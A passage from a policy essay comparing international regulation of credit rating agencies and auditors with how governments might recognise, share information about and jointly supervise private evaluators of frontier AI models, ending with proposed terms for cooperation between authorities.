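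2. The EU agency tells ESMA that it intends to endorse the affiliate's ratings, and ESMA assesses whether the agencies involved are ready.
3. The EU agency records an objective reason for producing each rating abroad, such as a borrower outside the EU.
4. The EU agency keeps checking the affiliate's policies and conduct, for instance by examining a sample of ratings in depth. If it finds a possible breach, it must tell ESMA and take suitable action, which may mean withdrawing the endorsement.

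Once an EU agency endorses a foreign affiliate's rating, a bank can use the rating as if the EU agency had issued it. The EU agency answers to ESMA and remains fully responsible for the rating. ESMA may struggle to get documents from an office in New York, but it has made clear that it can ask the endorsing agency directly about the affiliate's conduct. The cooperation agreement with the foreign regulator gives ESMA less power. ESMA (2026) describes its agreement with the securities regulator of the United Arab Emirates as a statement of intent that creates no legally binding obligations.

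The affiliate must meet requirements "at least as stringent as" most of the EU's own. ESMA's *Guidelines on the application of the endorsement regime under Article 4(3)* (2011) record that most respondents to its 2011 consultation on this test objected to making endorsement depend on whether the foreign country's law was equivalent, and wanted ESMA to look at how the agency behaved. The 2019 guidelines focus on conduct. An affiliate can't pass simply by obeying its home country's law, but it can adopt internal rules that achieve the objectives of the EU's requirements in practice. For example, it need not rotate analysts on the EU's timetable if it records how long each has covered a borrower, changes its teams gradually and has strong rules on conflicts of interest.

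This flexibility would suit AI evaluators, whose methods differ from firm to firm. The requirement for an objective reason would also be useful, because it stops a rating group from moving its work on European borrowers to a country with weak supervision. But ESMA lets a group keep its few specialists in a narrow field outside the EU, and an AI authority could make the same allowance for a rare skill such as biological testing.

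The EU has since applied endorsement to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. In draft guidelines, ESMA (2026) asks an applicant to explain why its presence in the EU is enough for effective oversight, and how it divides analysis and decisions between staff inside and outside the EU. An AI law would need a similar check to prevent an evaluator from qualifying with only a rented office and one compliance officer in the EU.

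### Certification of a small foreign agency

A foreign credit rating agency with no affiliate in the EU must seek certification. Before the agency can apply, the European Commission must decide that its home country has binding rules equivalent to the EU's and enforces them effectively, and ESMA must have a working cooperation agreement with the home regulator. EU law allows certification only if the agency's ratings are not systemically important to the finances of any member state. Certification covers ratings of borrowers and securities from outside the EU. ESMA can exempt the agency from having an office in the EU and from some rules on governance and rotation.

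A certified agency answers directly to ESMA, which can demand information from it, suspend the use of its ratings in the EU and withdraw its certification. The article that sets out these powers omits ESMA's powers to inspect offices and impose fines, so ESMA depends heavily on the home regulator.

Few credit rating agencies have taken this route. The July 2024 list on ESMA's *CRA Authorisation* page includes only three certified agencies: Japan Credit Rating Agency, HR Ratings de México and Egan-Jones. Kroll's American agency left the list in December 2020, three years after Kroll registered a company in Ireland. Small agencies may have little need for European recognition, and the wait for an equivalence decision probably also deters them.

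The Commission can also withdraw equivalence, as it did in 2019 for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore because their rules had not kept up with changes the EU made in 2013. Laws on AI evaluation will probably change faster, so recognition that depends on matching rules could lapse repeatedly.

Certification has another drawback for AI. The EU can supervise small foreign rating agencies lightly because they usually have little influence on the financial system. But a 15-person AI evaluator in London would be systemically important if it were the only outside group to test a model for deception and hundreds of millions of people used that model. An AI authority should decide how closely to supervise an evaluator based on what people use its findings for, rather than how many staff it has.

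### British ratings after Brexit

Having an EU affiliate became important for British credit rating agencies at the end of 2020. ESMA's *Endorsement of credit ratings elaborated in the United Kingdom* (2020) explains that agencies based there would lose their EU registration when the Brexit transition ended, because they would no longer be established in the EU. Its *Brexit* (2021) confirms that ESMA withdrew six registrations, although the firms' analysts and methods had not become worse.

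Five of the six agencies had arranged for an EU agency in the same group to endorse their ratings. ESMA had already found that the new British rules met its conditions and had agreed to cooperate with the British regulator. The agencies had also spent three years moving business to companies in the EU, since they would have no objective reason to keep rating most European borrowers from London.

The sixth, the Economist Intelligence Unit, had no EU agency to endorse its ratings and could not get certification because the Commission had made no equivalence decision about Britain. Its ratings therefore stopped counting under EU financial rules. Britain has been more open to foreign ratings. According to the FCA's *Use of credit ratings in the UK*, British agencies can endorse ratings from affiliates in the EU and ten other countries or territories, and EU agencies can apply for certification.

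The London evaluator would face the same problem as the Economist Intelligence Unit if the EU applied the rating rules to AI. The EU's law on ESG ratings avoids this problem for small foreign providers by letting them seek recognition through a legal representative in the EU, without an affiliate or an equivalence decision. An AI law could do the same, provided the representative held copies of the evaluator's records and had authority to hand them over.

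### American registration of foreign agencies

The United States has a simpler system. A foreign credit rating agency that wants to be an NRSRO applies to the SEC on the same form as an American one. The SEC does not first decide whether the agency's home country has equivalent rules, or any rules at all. Japan Credit Rating Agency registered with the SEC in September 2007 but not with Japan's own regulator until September 2010, according to its *Regulatory Affairs* page. ESMA certified it four months later, giving it approvals from three regulators.

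A credit rating agency can include affiliates in its US registration. On the form used in Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Application for Registration as a Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)* (2023), the applicant and any affiliates it names count as a single NRSRO. In the EU, however, each company registers separately, and ESMA's 2024 list includes six Moody's companies.

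| | EU endorsement | EU certification | US registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the regulator | The EU affiliate | The foreign agency | The foreign agency |
| Must the home country supervise agencies? | Yes | Yes, under equivalent rules | No |
| Does the agency need a local affiliate? | Yes | No | No |
| What a London AI evaluator would need under similar rules | A sister firm in the EU | An EU decision that British rules are equivalent | An application of its own |

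The American system would be the quickest for the London evaluator, particularly since Britain has no AI evaluation law that another country could judge equivalent. But the American authority would have to examine the firm from overseas without help from a British regulator, which is manageable for a handful of foreign firms.

### Product testing and accreditation

Product regulators can also accept work done abroad through mutual recognition agreements, in which each government lets approved bodies in the other country test products against its own rules. Under a US-EU agreement in force since 1998, for example, an American laboratory can test radio equipment against EU requirements, and the EU accepts the result. The two sides can keep different rules, but each has to trust the other to pick competent laboratories. The parts of the agreement on electrical safety and medical devices never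 worked as intended, largely because regulators were reluctant to rely on each other's choices.

Mutual recognition agreements also have to be updated when the rules they cover change. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update its agreement with Switzerland. Swiss manufacturers immediately lost their easy access to the EU market, and Swiss bodies could no longer approve devices for it.

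Accreditation bodies have a less formal arrangement, in which they assess one another, mostly through regional groups, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation ran it for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum ran it for certifiers, until the two merged at the start of 2026 to form Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

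If the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited the London evaluator as an inspection body, American members of the arrangement would accept the evaluator as competent for the work listed on its certificate. California and Illinois could still ignore the certificate, because those members are not governments.

Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body, which checks some high-risk AI systems before sale, must normally be established in a member state. Article 39 lets a foreign body do the same work only if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body either meets the Act's requirements or provides an equivalent level of compliance. The trade deal between the EU and Britain contains no general agreement of this kind, so accreditation in Britain would not be enough for a British body to do this work.

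None of this applies to evaluators of frontier models. The Code of Practice calls for qualified, independent evaluators but does not specify where they must be based. The EU therefore has stricter location rules for firms that check AI medical scanners than for firms that check whether a frontier model could help make a pathogen. Langenbucher would base the accreditation of AI gatekeepers on the notified-body system. If the EU also adopted that system's location rule, the London evaluator would need an international agreement or a European subsidiary before its work could count.

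### One report, several authorities

In the London example, the evaluator could use the same tests for all three purposes but would need to draw different conclusions for each. For Illinois, the evaluator would determine whether the developer has complied with state law, including requirements that don't concern a particular model. For the EU, it would determine whether the model's most serious risks are acceptable. California's agency would use the report to judge the evaluator, not the developer.

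The evaluator could write one technical report on what it tested, how the model behaved, which harness it used and how uncertain the results were. It could add a short section for each law. An authority that recognised the evaluator would accept that it was competent and independent, but would still have to read the section on its own law. With one evaluator, the developer would not have to give three teams access to the same unreleased model, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

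The next table shows what each authority could do to the evaluator itself. The last row marks the main gaps and duplications.

| Authority | License it | Inspect its work | Demand documents from it | Punish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | No | Under general law only | Under general law only |
| Illinois | No | No | Can read the full audit report | Probably under general law only |
| California, under SB 813 | Can designate it | Can check the claims in its application | Application and yearly reports | Can end its designation |
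| European Commission | No | No | No, but can demand them from the developer | No, but can fine the developer |
| US federal agency, if Congress passes a licensing bill | Yes | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Can suspend or revoke its licence |
| Gap or duplication | Duplication: California and a federal agency | Gap: no regular inspection | Duplication: similar questions about skill and conflicts | Gap: no specialist regulator can fine it |

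Three governments would have an interest in this report, but none would regularly inspect the work behind it. The developer itself would decide, separately for Illinois and the EU, whether the evaluator was qualified. From 2029, the evaluator would also have to join California's registry if it audited the developer's compliance with that state's law.

Getting documents from a foreign evaluator is slow if it resists, because the authority may need a foreign court's help. A law can avoid much of this delay by requiring the evaluator to agree in advance to produce its records, and providing that its reports will not be accepted if it breaks the agreement. There is a precedent in American audit law, which requires foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States to register with the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. China kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for years. In 2020 Congress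 threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. Illinois could not threaten a foreign government like this, but it could tell developers to stop using an evaluator that withheld its records.

### State and federal licences

The London evaluator could face a similar problem within the United States. If California, Ohio and several other states each created their own licence, it would need all of them to work nationwide. States have avoided this problem in other professions. A certified public accountant licensed in one state can usually work in another without a second licence, because nearly all states have broadly similar requirements and accept each other's licences. State AI laws currently differ too much for that. Illinois requires audits but has no process for approving auditors, while California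 approves evaluators without making audits mandatory.

Congress could replace state licences with a federal one, and federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would explicitly override some state AI laws. If such an override covered only laws on developers, it could end the Illinois audits but leave California's rules for evaluators in place. If it also covered laws on evaluators, California could lose both the IVO scheme and the registry.

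Under the law on credit rating agencies, a state may not require an agency registered with the SEC to obtain a state licence as well, but it can still sue the agency for fraud, as several states did with S&P. This is a sensible compromise, and an AI law could copy it by requiring evaluators to hold only one American licence while still letting states act against dishonest ones.

The greatest danger would be a gap in compulsory audits. If an override took effect when the president signed it, but the federal agency needed two years to license its first evaluator, developers could go two years without a compulsory audit. Congress could prevent this by keeping state audit rules in force until enough federally licensed evaluators were available.

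Attempts to override state AI laws without a federal replacement have met strong resistance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a presidential order can't repeal them. In Congress, Jay Obernolte supports the FRONTIER AI Act, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, called in September for a committee vote on it, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

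A federal licence could also shut the London evaluator out. Members of Congress might not want a foreign firm to read a leading developer's unredacted records, and could limit licences to American firms. That would protect secrets but exclude some of the few qualified people. Security checks on individual staff would be better, at least for firms from allied countries.

### Would developers choose the most lenient country?

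The main objection to recognition is that it lets developers pick an evaluator from the country with the weakest supervision. Medical devices are good evidence that this can happen. A manufacturer could hire a notified body in any EU country, and its approval was valid in every other. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with faults like those of models already withdrawn from sale, and found a notified body willing to approve it.

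The EU responded with much stricter checks on notified bodies, including joint assessments by officials from several countries. Standards probably improved, but only about 20 bodies had approval when the new medical device rules took effect in 2021. Manufacturers had to wait for certification, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years so that hospitals would not run short of devices. AI evaluation starts with far fewer firms, so it could face a shortage of approved evaluators sooner.

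Separate licences would burden small evaluators. Suppose an evaluator has 20 staff, six authorities each require their own licence, and each licence takes up half of one person's time. The work would occupy three people, or 15% of the staff. If five of the authorities recognised the sixth's licence, and each asked only for a short yearly filing that took a tenth of one person's time, the total would fall to one person, or 5%. A large accounting firm could easily manage six licences, so requiring all six would favour big firms over specialists like SecureBio.

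An authority can recognise foreign evaluators without fully trusting their home regulator. In the earlier invented example of a lenient assessor, leniency became unprofitable once the chance of exposure reached 5%. Suppose a lax home regulator would discover only 2% of lenient reports. If the authority relying on those reports repeated enough tests to discover 4% by itself, the combined chance of exposure would be about 5.9%, just enough to make leniency unprofitable. The relying authority would not have to license the evaluator again, but it would need the records, a saved copy of the model and the power to stop accepting the evaluator's reports.

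Letting a public body assign the evaluator would address the objection more directly, but the body would still need to keep incompetent foreign firms out of its pool.

According to Jefferson Public Radio, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest developers to follow the statement's guidelines. However, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an international framework for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create before the United States has one of its own.

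He is probably right about a full framework, which would need agreement on what evaluators should test. Accepting evidence of competence from abroad is much easier. The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, but California's agency must publish its criteria by May 2027 and could say in them that it will consider foreign accreditation. The London evaluator could then show California its British certificate and spend its time explaining the parts of its work that no accreditation body has checked.

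## Cooperation between regulators

A foreign accreditation certificate would show California regulators that a London evaluator was competent when the accreditor's assessors last visited. If a British investigation later found that the evaluator had invented test results, the California regulators would learn of it only if someone in Britain was willing and legally able to tell them. Financial regulators have several ways to share such information. The weakest is a common code of conduct. A memorandum lets them request evidence from one another, a supervisory college brings together the regulators of one large firm, and a joint inspection lets them examine the firm's files together. For rating agencies, the common framework comes from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of securities regulators that cannot make law.

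### A shared code of conduct

IOSCO first published its code for rating agencies in 2004, when few countries regulated them. Under the current version, *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2015), an agency should refuse to rate a security if it lacks the necessary data or expertise, and should keep records detailed enough to reconstruct how it reached a rating. Each agency should also publish its own code and explain how any departure from IOSCO's version still achieves the same aims. National law takes precedence over IOSCO's code.

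In 2009 IOSCO reviewed how far credit rating agencies had followed its code. The big three had adopted most of it, and most of the others had adopted the original version but not the 2008 changes. Only a handful had not meaningfully adopted it at all. But the code was more than two years old when mortgage ratings began to fail in 2007, so adopting it did not guarantee good ratings. The code may have helped regulators more than investors. IOSCO later found its underlying principles in every national rating law it reviewed, so regulators in different countries now ask agencies similar questions.

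### Requests for evidence

Under IOSCO's multilateral memorandum of 2002, a regulator investigating possible misconduct can ask a foreign regulator for evidence such as bank records or the names of a company's real owners. Markets Media's *IOSCO tightens cross border cooperation* explains that signatories must ensure that bank secrecy and similar laws don't prevent them from answering. The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year. Twenty years later, IOSCO counted 129, which had made more than 5,500 requests in the previous year.

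According to *IOSCO* (2013), a briefing by the law firm CMS, IOSCO put some pressure on regulators outside the memorandum by deciding to gradually reduce their influence over its main decisions. It did so because their countries could become havens for wrongdoers.

A stronger version followed in 2017. SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU* explains that signatories to this version can also obtain and share auditors' working papers and compel people to attend interviews. An AI authority would need both powers to investigate a foreign evaluator. But only 30 regulators had signed by May 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). Many of the others would probably need new powers from their legislatures before they could sign.

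Both memoranda depend on one regulator asking another for information. California would have no reason to request the London evaluator's files if it didn't know that the British regulator had found a problem.

### Colleges for the big three

Regulators in a supervisory college are meant to share information without waiting to be asked. IOSCO's *Supervisory Colleges for Credit Rating Agencies* (2013) recommends colleges only for large rating agencies with branches or affiliates in several countries. A regulator can join if the rating agency has a significant office in its territory and the regulator has the power to inspect that office, demand documents and punish violations. The regulator must also be willing to share what it knows and able to keep other members' information confidential. Regulators that oversee only a minor office can attend a wider group, which meets less often and receives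 less detailed information. IOSCO wanted to keep the main group small because members might speak less openly in a large one.

The regulator in a rating agency's home country normally chairs its college. Members meet in person at least once a year and hold calls in between. The colleges for S&P, Moody's and Fitch first met in New York in November 2013. The SEC chairs those for S&P and Moody's, and ESMA chairs the one for Fitch.

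Members can share inspection findings and information about an agency's rating models, conflicts of interest, sources of revenue and changes of management. For example, if staff at one office mishandled confidential information, the regulator there could ask the others to check for the same problem in their countries. One regulator could also collect documents for all of them, so that the agency wouldn't have to answer the same question several times.

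A college can't register, fine or suspend a rating agency. Each regulator makes its own decisions, and a member that wants to use shared information in an enforcement case must follow a separate agreement. IOSCO's members discussed stronger bodies in 2009, including one that would examine agencies worldwide, but thought a college would raise fewer legal difficulties. None of the four rating agencies that commented on the plan for colleges opposed it. The colleges meet in private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether they have improved supervision.

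Members can also agree to inspect an agency together. Some regulators are not allowed to give foreign colleagues their written findings, but can describe the main points aloud. A joint inspection avoids this restriction because the foreign inspectors see the evidence for themselves. The host country must still let them in.

### American inspectors and Chinese audits

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, had a legal duty to inspect the auditors of more than 200 Chinese companies that sold shares in the United States. For years, Chinese authorities denied it access to audit firms on the mainland and to files in Hong Kong about mainland clients. They cited national sovereignty and the protection of state secrets, since the auditor of an oil company or a telephone network may hold sensitive records.

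In 2013 the PCAOB and two Chinese authorities signed a memorandum agreeing to exchange documents for investigations, but the PCAOB later complained that it received too few documents and that they came too late. The SEC meanwhile brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big four accounting firms for withholding working papers. The firms argued that Chinese law forbade them to comply. A judge ordered a six-month suspension in 2014, and the following year the firms settled for $500,000 each. The PCAOB still could not carry out regular inspections in China.

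In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocks the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally reported that authorities in China and Hong Kong were obstructing its inspections.

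The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a new agreement in August 2022. It let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese, see complete working papers, keep the information it needed and interview staff. That autumn, more than 30 PCAOB employees spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and reviewed eight audits by two firms, KPMG's mainland affiliate and PwC in Hong Kong. In seven of the eight, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction in December 2022. A year later, it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. The PCAOB is not known to have reported China for obstruction again, but the law still provides for a trading ban in 2026.

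Before 2020, China lost almost nothing by refusing. Its companies could still raise money in New York, and American investors bore the risk of unchecked audits. The new law made Chinese companies bear the consequences and set a deadline. It also left the SEC no discretion, so Beijing could not expect American officials to trade the ban away in another negotiation. The timing may also have helped, since China's economy was slowing in 2022 and its companies needed foreign capital.

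The sanction did not make every file available. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, China Life and three other state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their auditors probably held some of the records China most wanted to protect.

Regulators can sometimes gain access to foreign files without threats. Several European countries had also kept the PCAOB out, partly because American law prevented it from sharing confidential findings with them in return. Congress removed that restriction in 2010, and Britain and Switzerland reached agreements with the PCAOB the next year. Their objections were largely about reciprocity and confidentiality, which an agreement could settle, whereas China objected to foreigners seeing the files at all.

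### Cooperation on AI so far

Governments already cooperate on testing models. Ten of them founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, which has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain took over as coordinator when the name changed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

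In the network's joint exercises, institutes compare their testing methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in 2024, on one of Meta's models. Later exercises covered more languages and also tested AI agents. If two institutes test the same model and get different scores, they can look for the cause in their prompts or scoring, which should eventually make evaluations from different countries easier to compare. The exercises do not check whether a private evaluator has done its work honestly.

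In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics the guidance covers, including choosing suitable benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping appropriate logs. Along with AEF-1, the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, the guidance is the closest thing AI has to IOSCO's code. A government could strengthen it by asking each evaluator to publish which parts it does not follow and why.

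The American member, CAISI, is in a weak position. It has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). Foreign institutes may hesitate to send it confidential findings if they think politicians direct its work.

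On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement on frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks," but did not explain who would decide which evaluators are qualified. They also called on governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

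Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a compulsory testing regime. Half of the network's ten members (the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea) did not sign at the launch, and neither did China. Nearly 30 countries had backed the statement by October.

The United States and China are holding separate talks. On 20 September, senior officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that week, Axios reported that the two countries would open a channel for discussing AI incidents and begin what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The channel could be used to warn about an escaped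 agent, but nothing announced so far suggests that it would be used to warn about an evaluator.

None of these arrangements, as governments have described them, covers the supervision of private evaluators. An institute that learned that an evaluation firm had invented results would have no agreed way to tell the authorities that rely on that firm, and no duty to do so.

### Why AI files are harder to share

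An evaluator's files may contain instructions for making a pathogen or a working attack on a bank's software. Canada's AI institute argues for sharing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but withholding dangerous test questions and details of how to get past a model's safeguards. Regulators could often follow the same rule with each other. A British regulator could tell a Californian one that an evaluator had reported 40 biology tests but run only 25, and it would not need to reveal any of the questions. It would have to share more if the dispute were about the quality of the questions.

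Those files also contain the developer's trade secrets, such as training data and notes on unreleased models. The developer gave them to the evaluator under contract and may object to a foreign official reading them, especially one whose government supports a rival company. The Chinese audit agreement is a model for a possible compromise. American inspectors could see complete files, but they used special procedures to view certain sensitive material, such as personal data, without taking copies. AI regulators could likewise read the most sensitive records on a computer at the evaluator's office and take away only their own notes.

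American export controls can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even in an office in San Francisco. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have controlled the parameters of some advanced models, but it dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. If another administration revived the rule, which is possible, a British inspector might need an American licence to repeat a test on a saved copy of a model, and getting one could take longer than the inspection. Regulators should apply in advance for licences that cover named inspectors.

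Some tests involve classified information about weapons or cyberattacks, so inspectors would need security clearance. A clearance from one country does not automatically count in another, and staff at a state agency may have none. A cleared official could check the classified part of a file and tell the other regulators whether it supported the evaluator's conclusion. Those regulators would have to trust the official's judgement. This is easier for Britain and the United States, which have long shared intelligence, than for most pairs of countries.

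The largest obstacle to cooperation is that most countries have no regulator for these evaluators. Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor CAISSI has the legal power over private evaluators that it would need to join a college of regulators. California's agency comes closest, but it lacks a clear power to inspect the evaluators it designates.

California could sign an agreement with a foreign authority if it created no binding treaty obligations. It has made similar agreements before, including one with Quebec to link their carbon markets. The federal government challenged that agreement, and a federal court ruled in California's favour in 2020. California would still need a foreign counterpart. Giving Britain's institute the power to license evaluators would create one quickly, but the institute would then supervise firms whose testing overlaps with its own. A separate British regulator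 would avoid this conflict but take longer to set up.

### Terms for one evaluator

A college would be excessive for an evaluator with 20 staff in one office. IOSCO itself recommends less formal cooperation for smaller rating agencies. Authorities that rely on the same evaluator could sign a short agreement about that firm alone, with these minimum terms:

- **Notice.** An authority tells the others within two working days if it suspends or otherwise punishes the evaluator, and gives its reasons and main evidence. It also warns them when it opens a formal investigation.
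- **Working papers.** Any authority that has accepted a report can see the file behind it within ten working days. The evaluator consents to this when it applies for approval, and its contracts with developers must allow it.
- **Confidentiality.** Authorities use the files only to supervise the evaluator, unless the authority that supplied them agrees to another use. Each confirms beforehand that its public records law lets it keep them secret.
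- **Lead supervisor.** The authority where most of the evaluator's staff work carries out the regular inspections and invites the others to join. If that country has no authority, the one that relies on the most reports takes the lead.
- **Disagreement.** Each authority decides for itself whether to accept the evaluator's reports. One that departs from the lead supervisor's decision publishes its reasons within 30 days, leaving out any secrets.
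- **Refusal.** If an authority or the evaluator withholds a file, the others may stop accepting the reports concerned.

The last term penalizes refusal because, in the Chinese audit dispute, an agreement without such a penalty achieved little. The penalty would hurt the evaluator even when its government was to blame, but the evaluator could then press that government to release the file. Developers would have a reason to do the same.

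The lead supervisor would have considerable influence because the other authorities would rely mostly on its inspections for information about the evaluator. It might also be lenient with a local firm. Joint inspections would reduce this risk, as would letting any authority ask for a particular file to be inspected.

### One suspension, two answers

Suppose that by 2028 a British licensing authority is the lead supervisor for a London evaluator. The authority reviews the firm's 12 reports from the past year on AI models' hacking abilities, finds that three contain results for tests nobody ran, and suspends the firm from this kind of work. California has designated the same evaluator, and a developer in San Francisco is citing one of the 12 reports as proof that its new model is safe to release.

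Without an agreement, California might read about the suspension in the press but not learn which reports were false. If it chose four of the 12 files at random and checked them perfectly, it would have about a 25% chance of missing all three false ones. Meanwhile, the developer could release the model.

With the agreement, California would have the British evidence within two days. It should then stop accepting the firm's hacking reports for up to 30 days while it reads the files. An automatic pause for every suspension would go too far, because an authority may suspend a firm for reasons that have nothing to do with its work abroad. The response should depend on what the first authority found:

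| Reason for the British suspension | California's first response |
|---|---|
| Invented or altered results | Pause all reports by the people involved |
| Lack of skill in one kind of test | Pause reports on that kind of test |
| Late filing or another breach of a purely British rule | Keep accepting reports |
| No evidence supplied | Keep accepting reports and ask for the file |

The last row protects an evaluator whose government suspends it for criticising a favoured company.

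Suppose the San Francisco developer's report is not one of the three false ones, and British and Californian inspectors get similar results when they repeat a random sample of its tests on a saved copy of the model. California could accept that report again while Britain kept the firm suspended. These decisions would be compatible because California's would concern only the finished report, while Britain would be deciding whether to trust the firm with new work.

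California and Britain would really disagree if California also accepted new hacking reports from the evaluator. California might argue that the evaluator had dismissed the two people responsible, while Britain thought the managers should have noticed. California would have to publish its reasons, and the EU and Illinois could then compare the two positions. The agreement could not force California to change its decision. But developers that wanted a report to be accepted everywhere would probably hire another evaluator, so this one would have a strong reason to satisfy the British authority.

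A 30-day pause could delay the developer's release even if the report on its model is sound, and an evaluator suspended by mistake would lose a month's work in several jurisdictions at once. The pause should therefore end automatically after 30 days unless California finds a problem of its own, and immediately if a British appeal overturns the suspension.

California can put part of this in place before Britain has any authority. It must publish its criteria for designating evaluators by May 2027, and these could require each designated evaluator to report any foreign sanction within two working days and to let other regulators see its files. A dishonest firm might hide a sanction, but doing so would give California a simple reason to end the designation.
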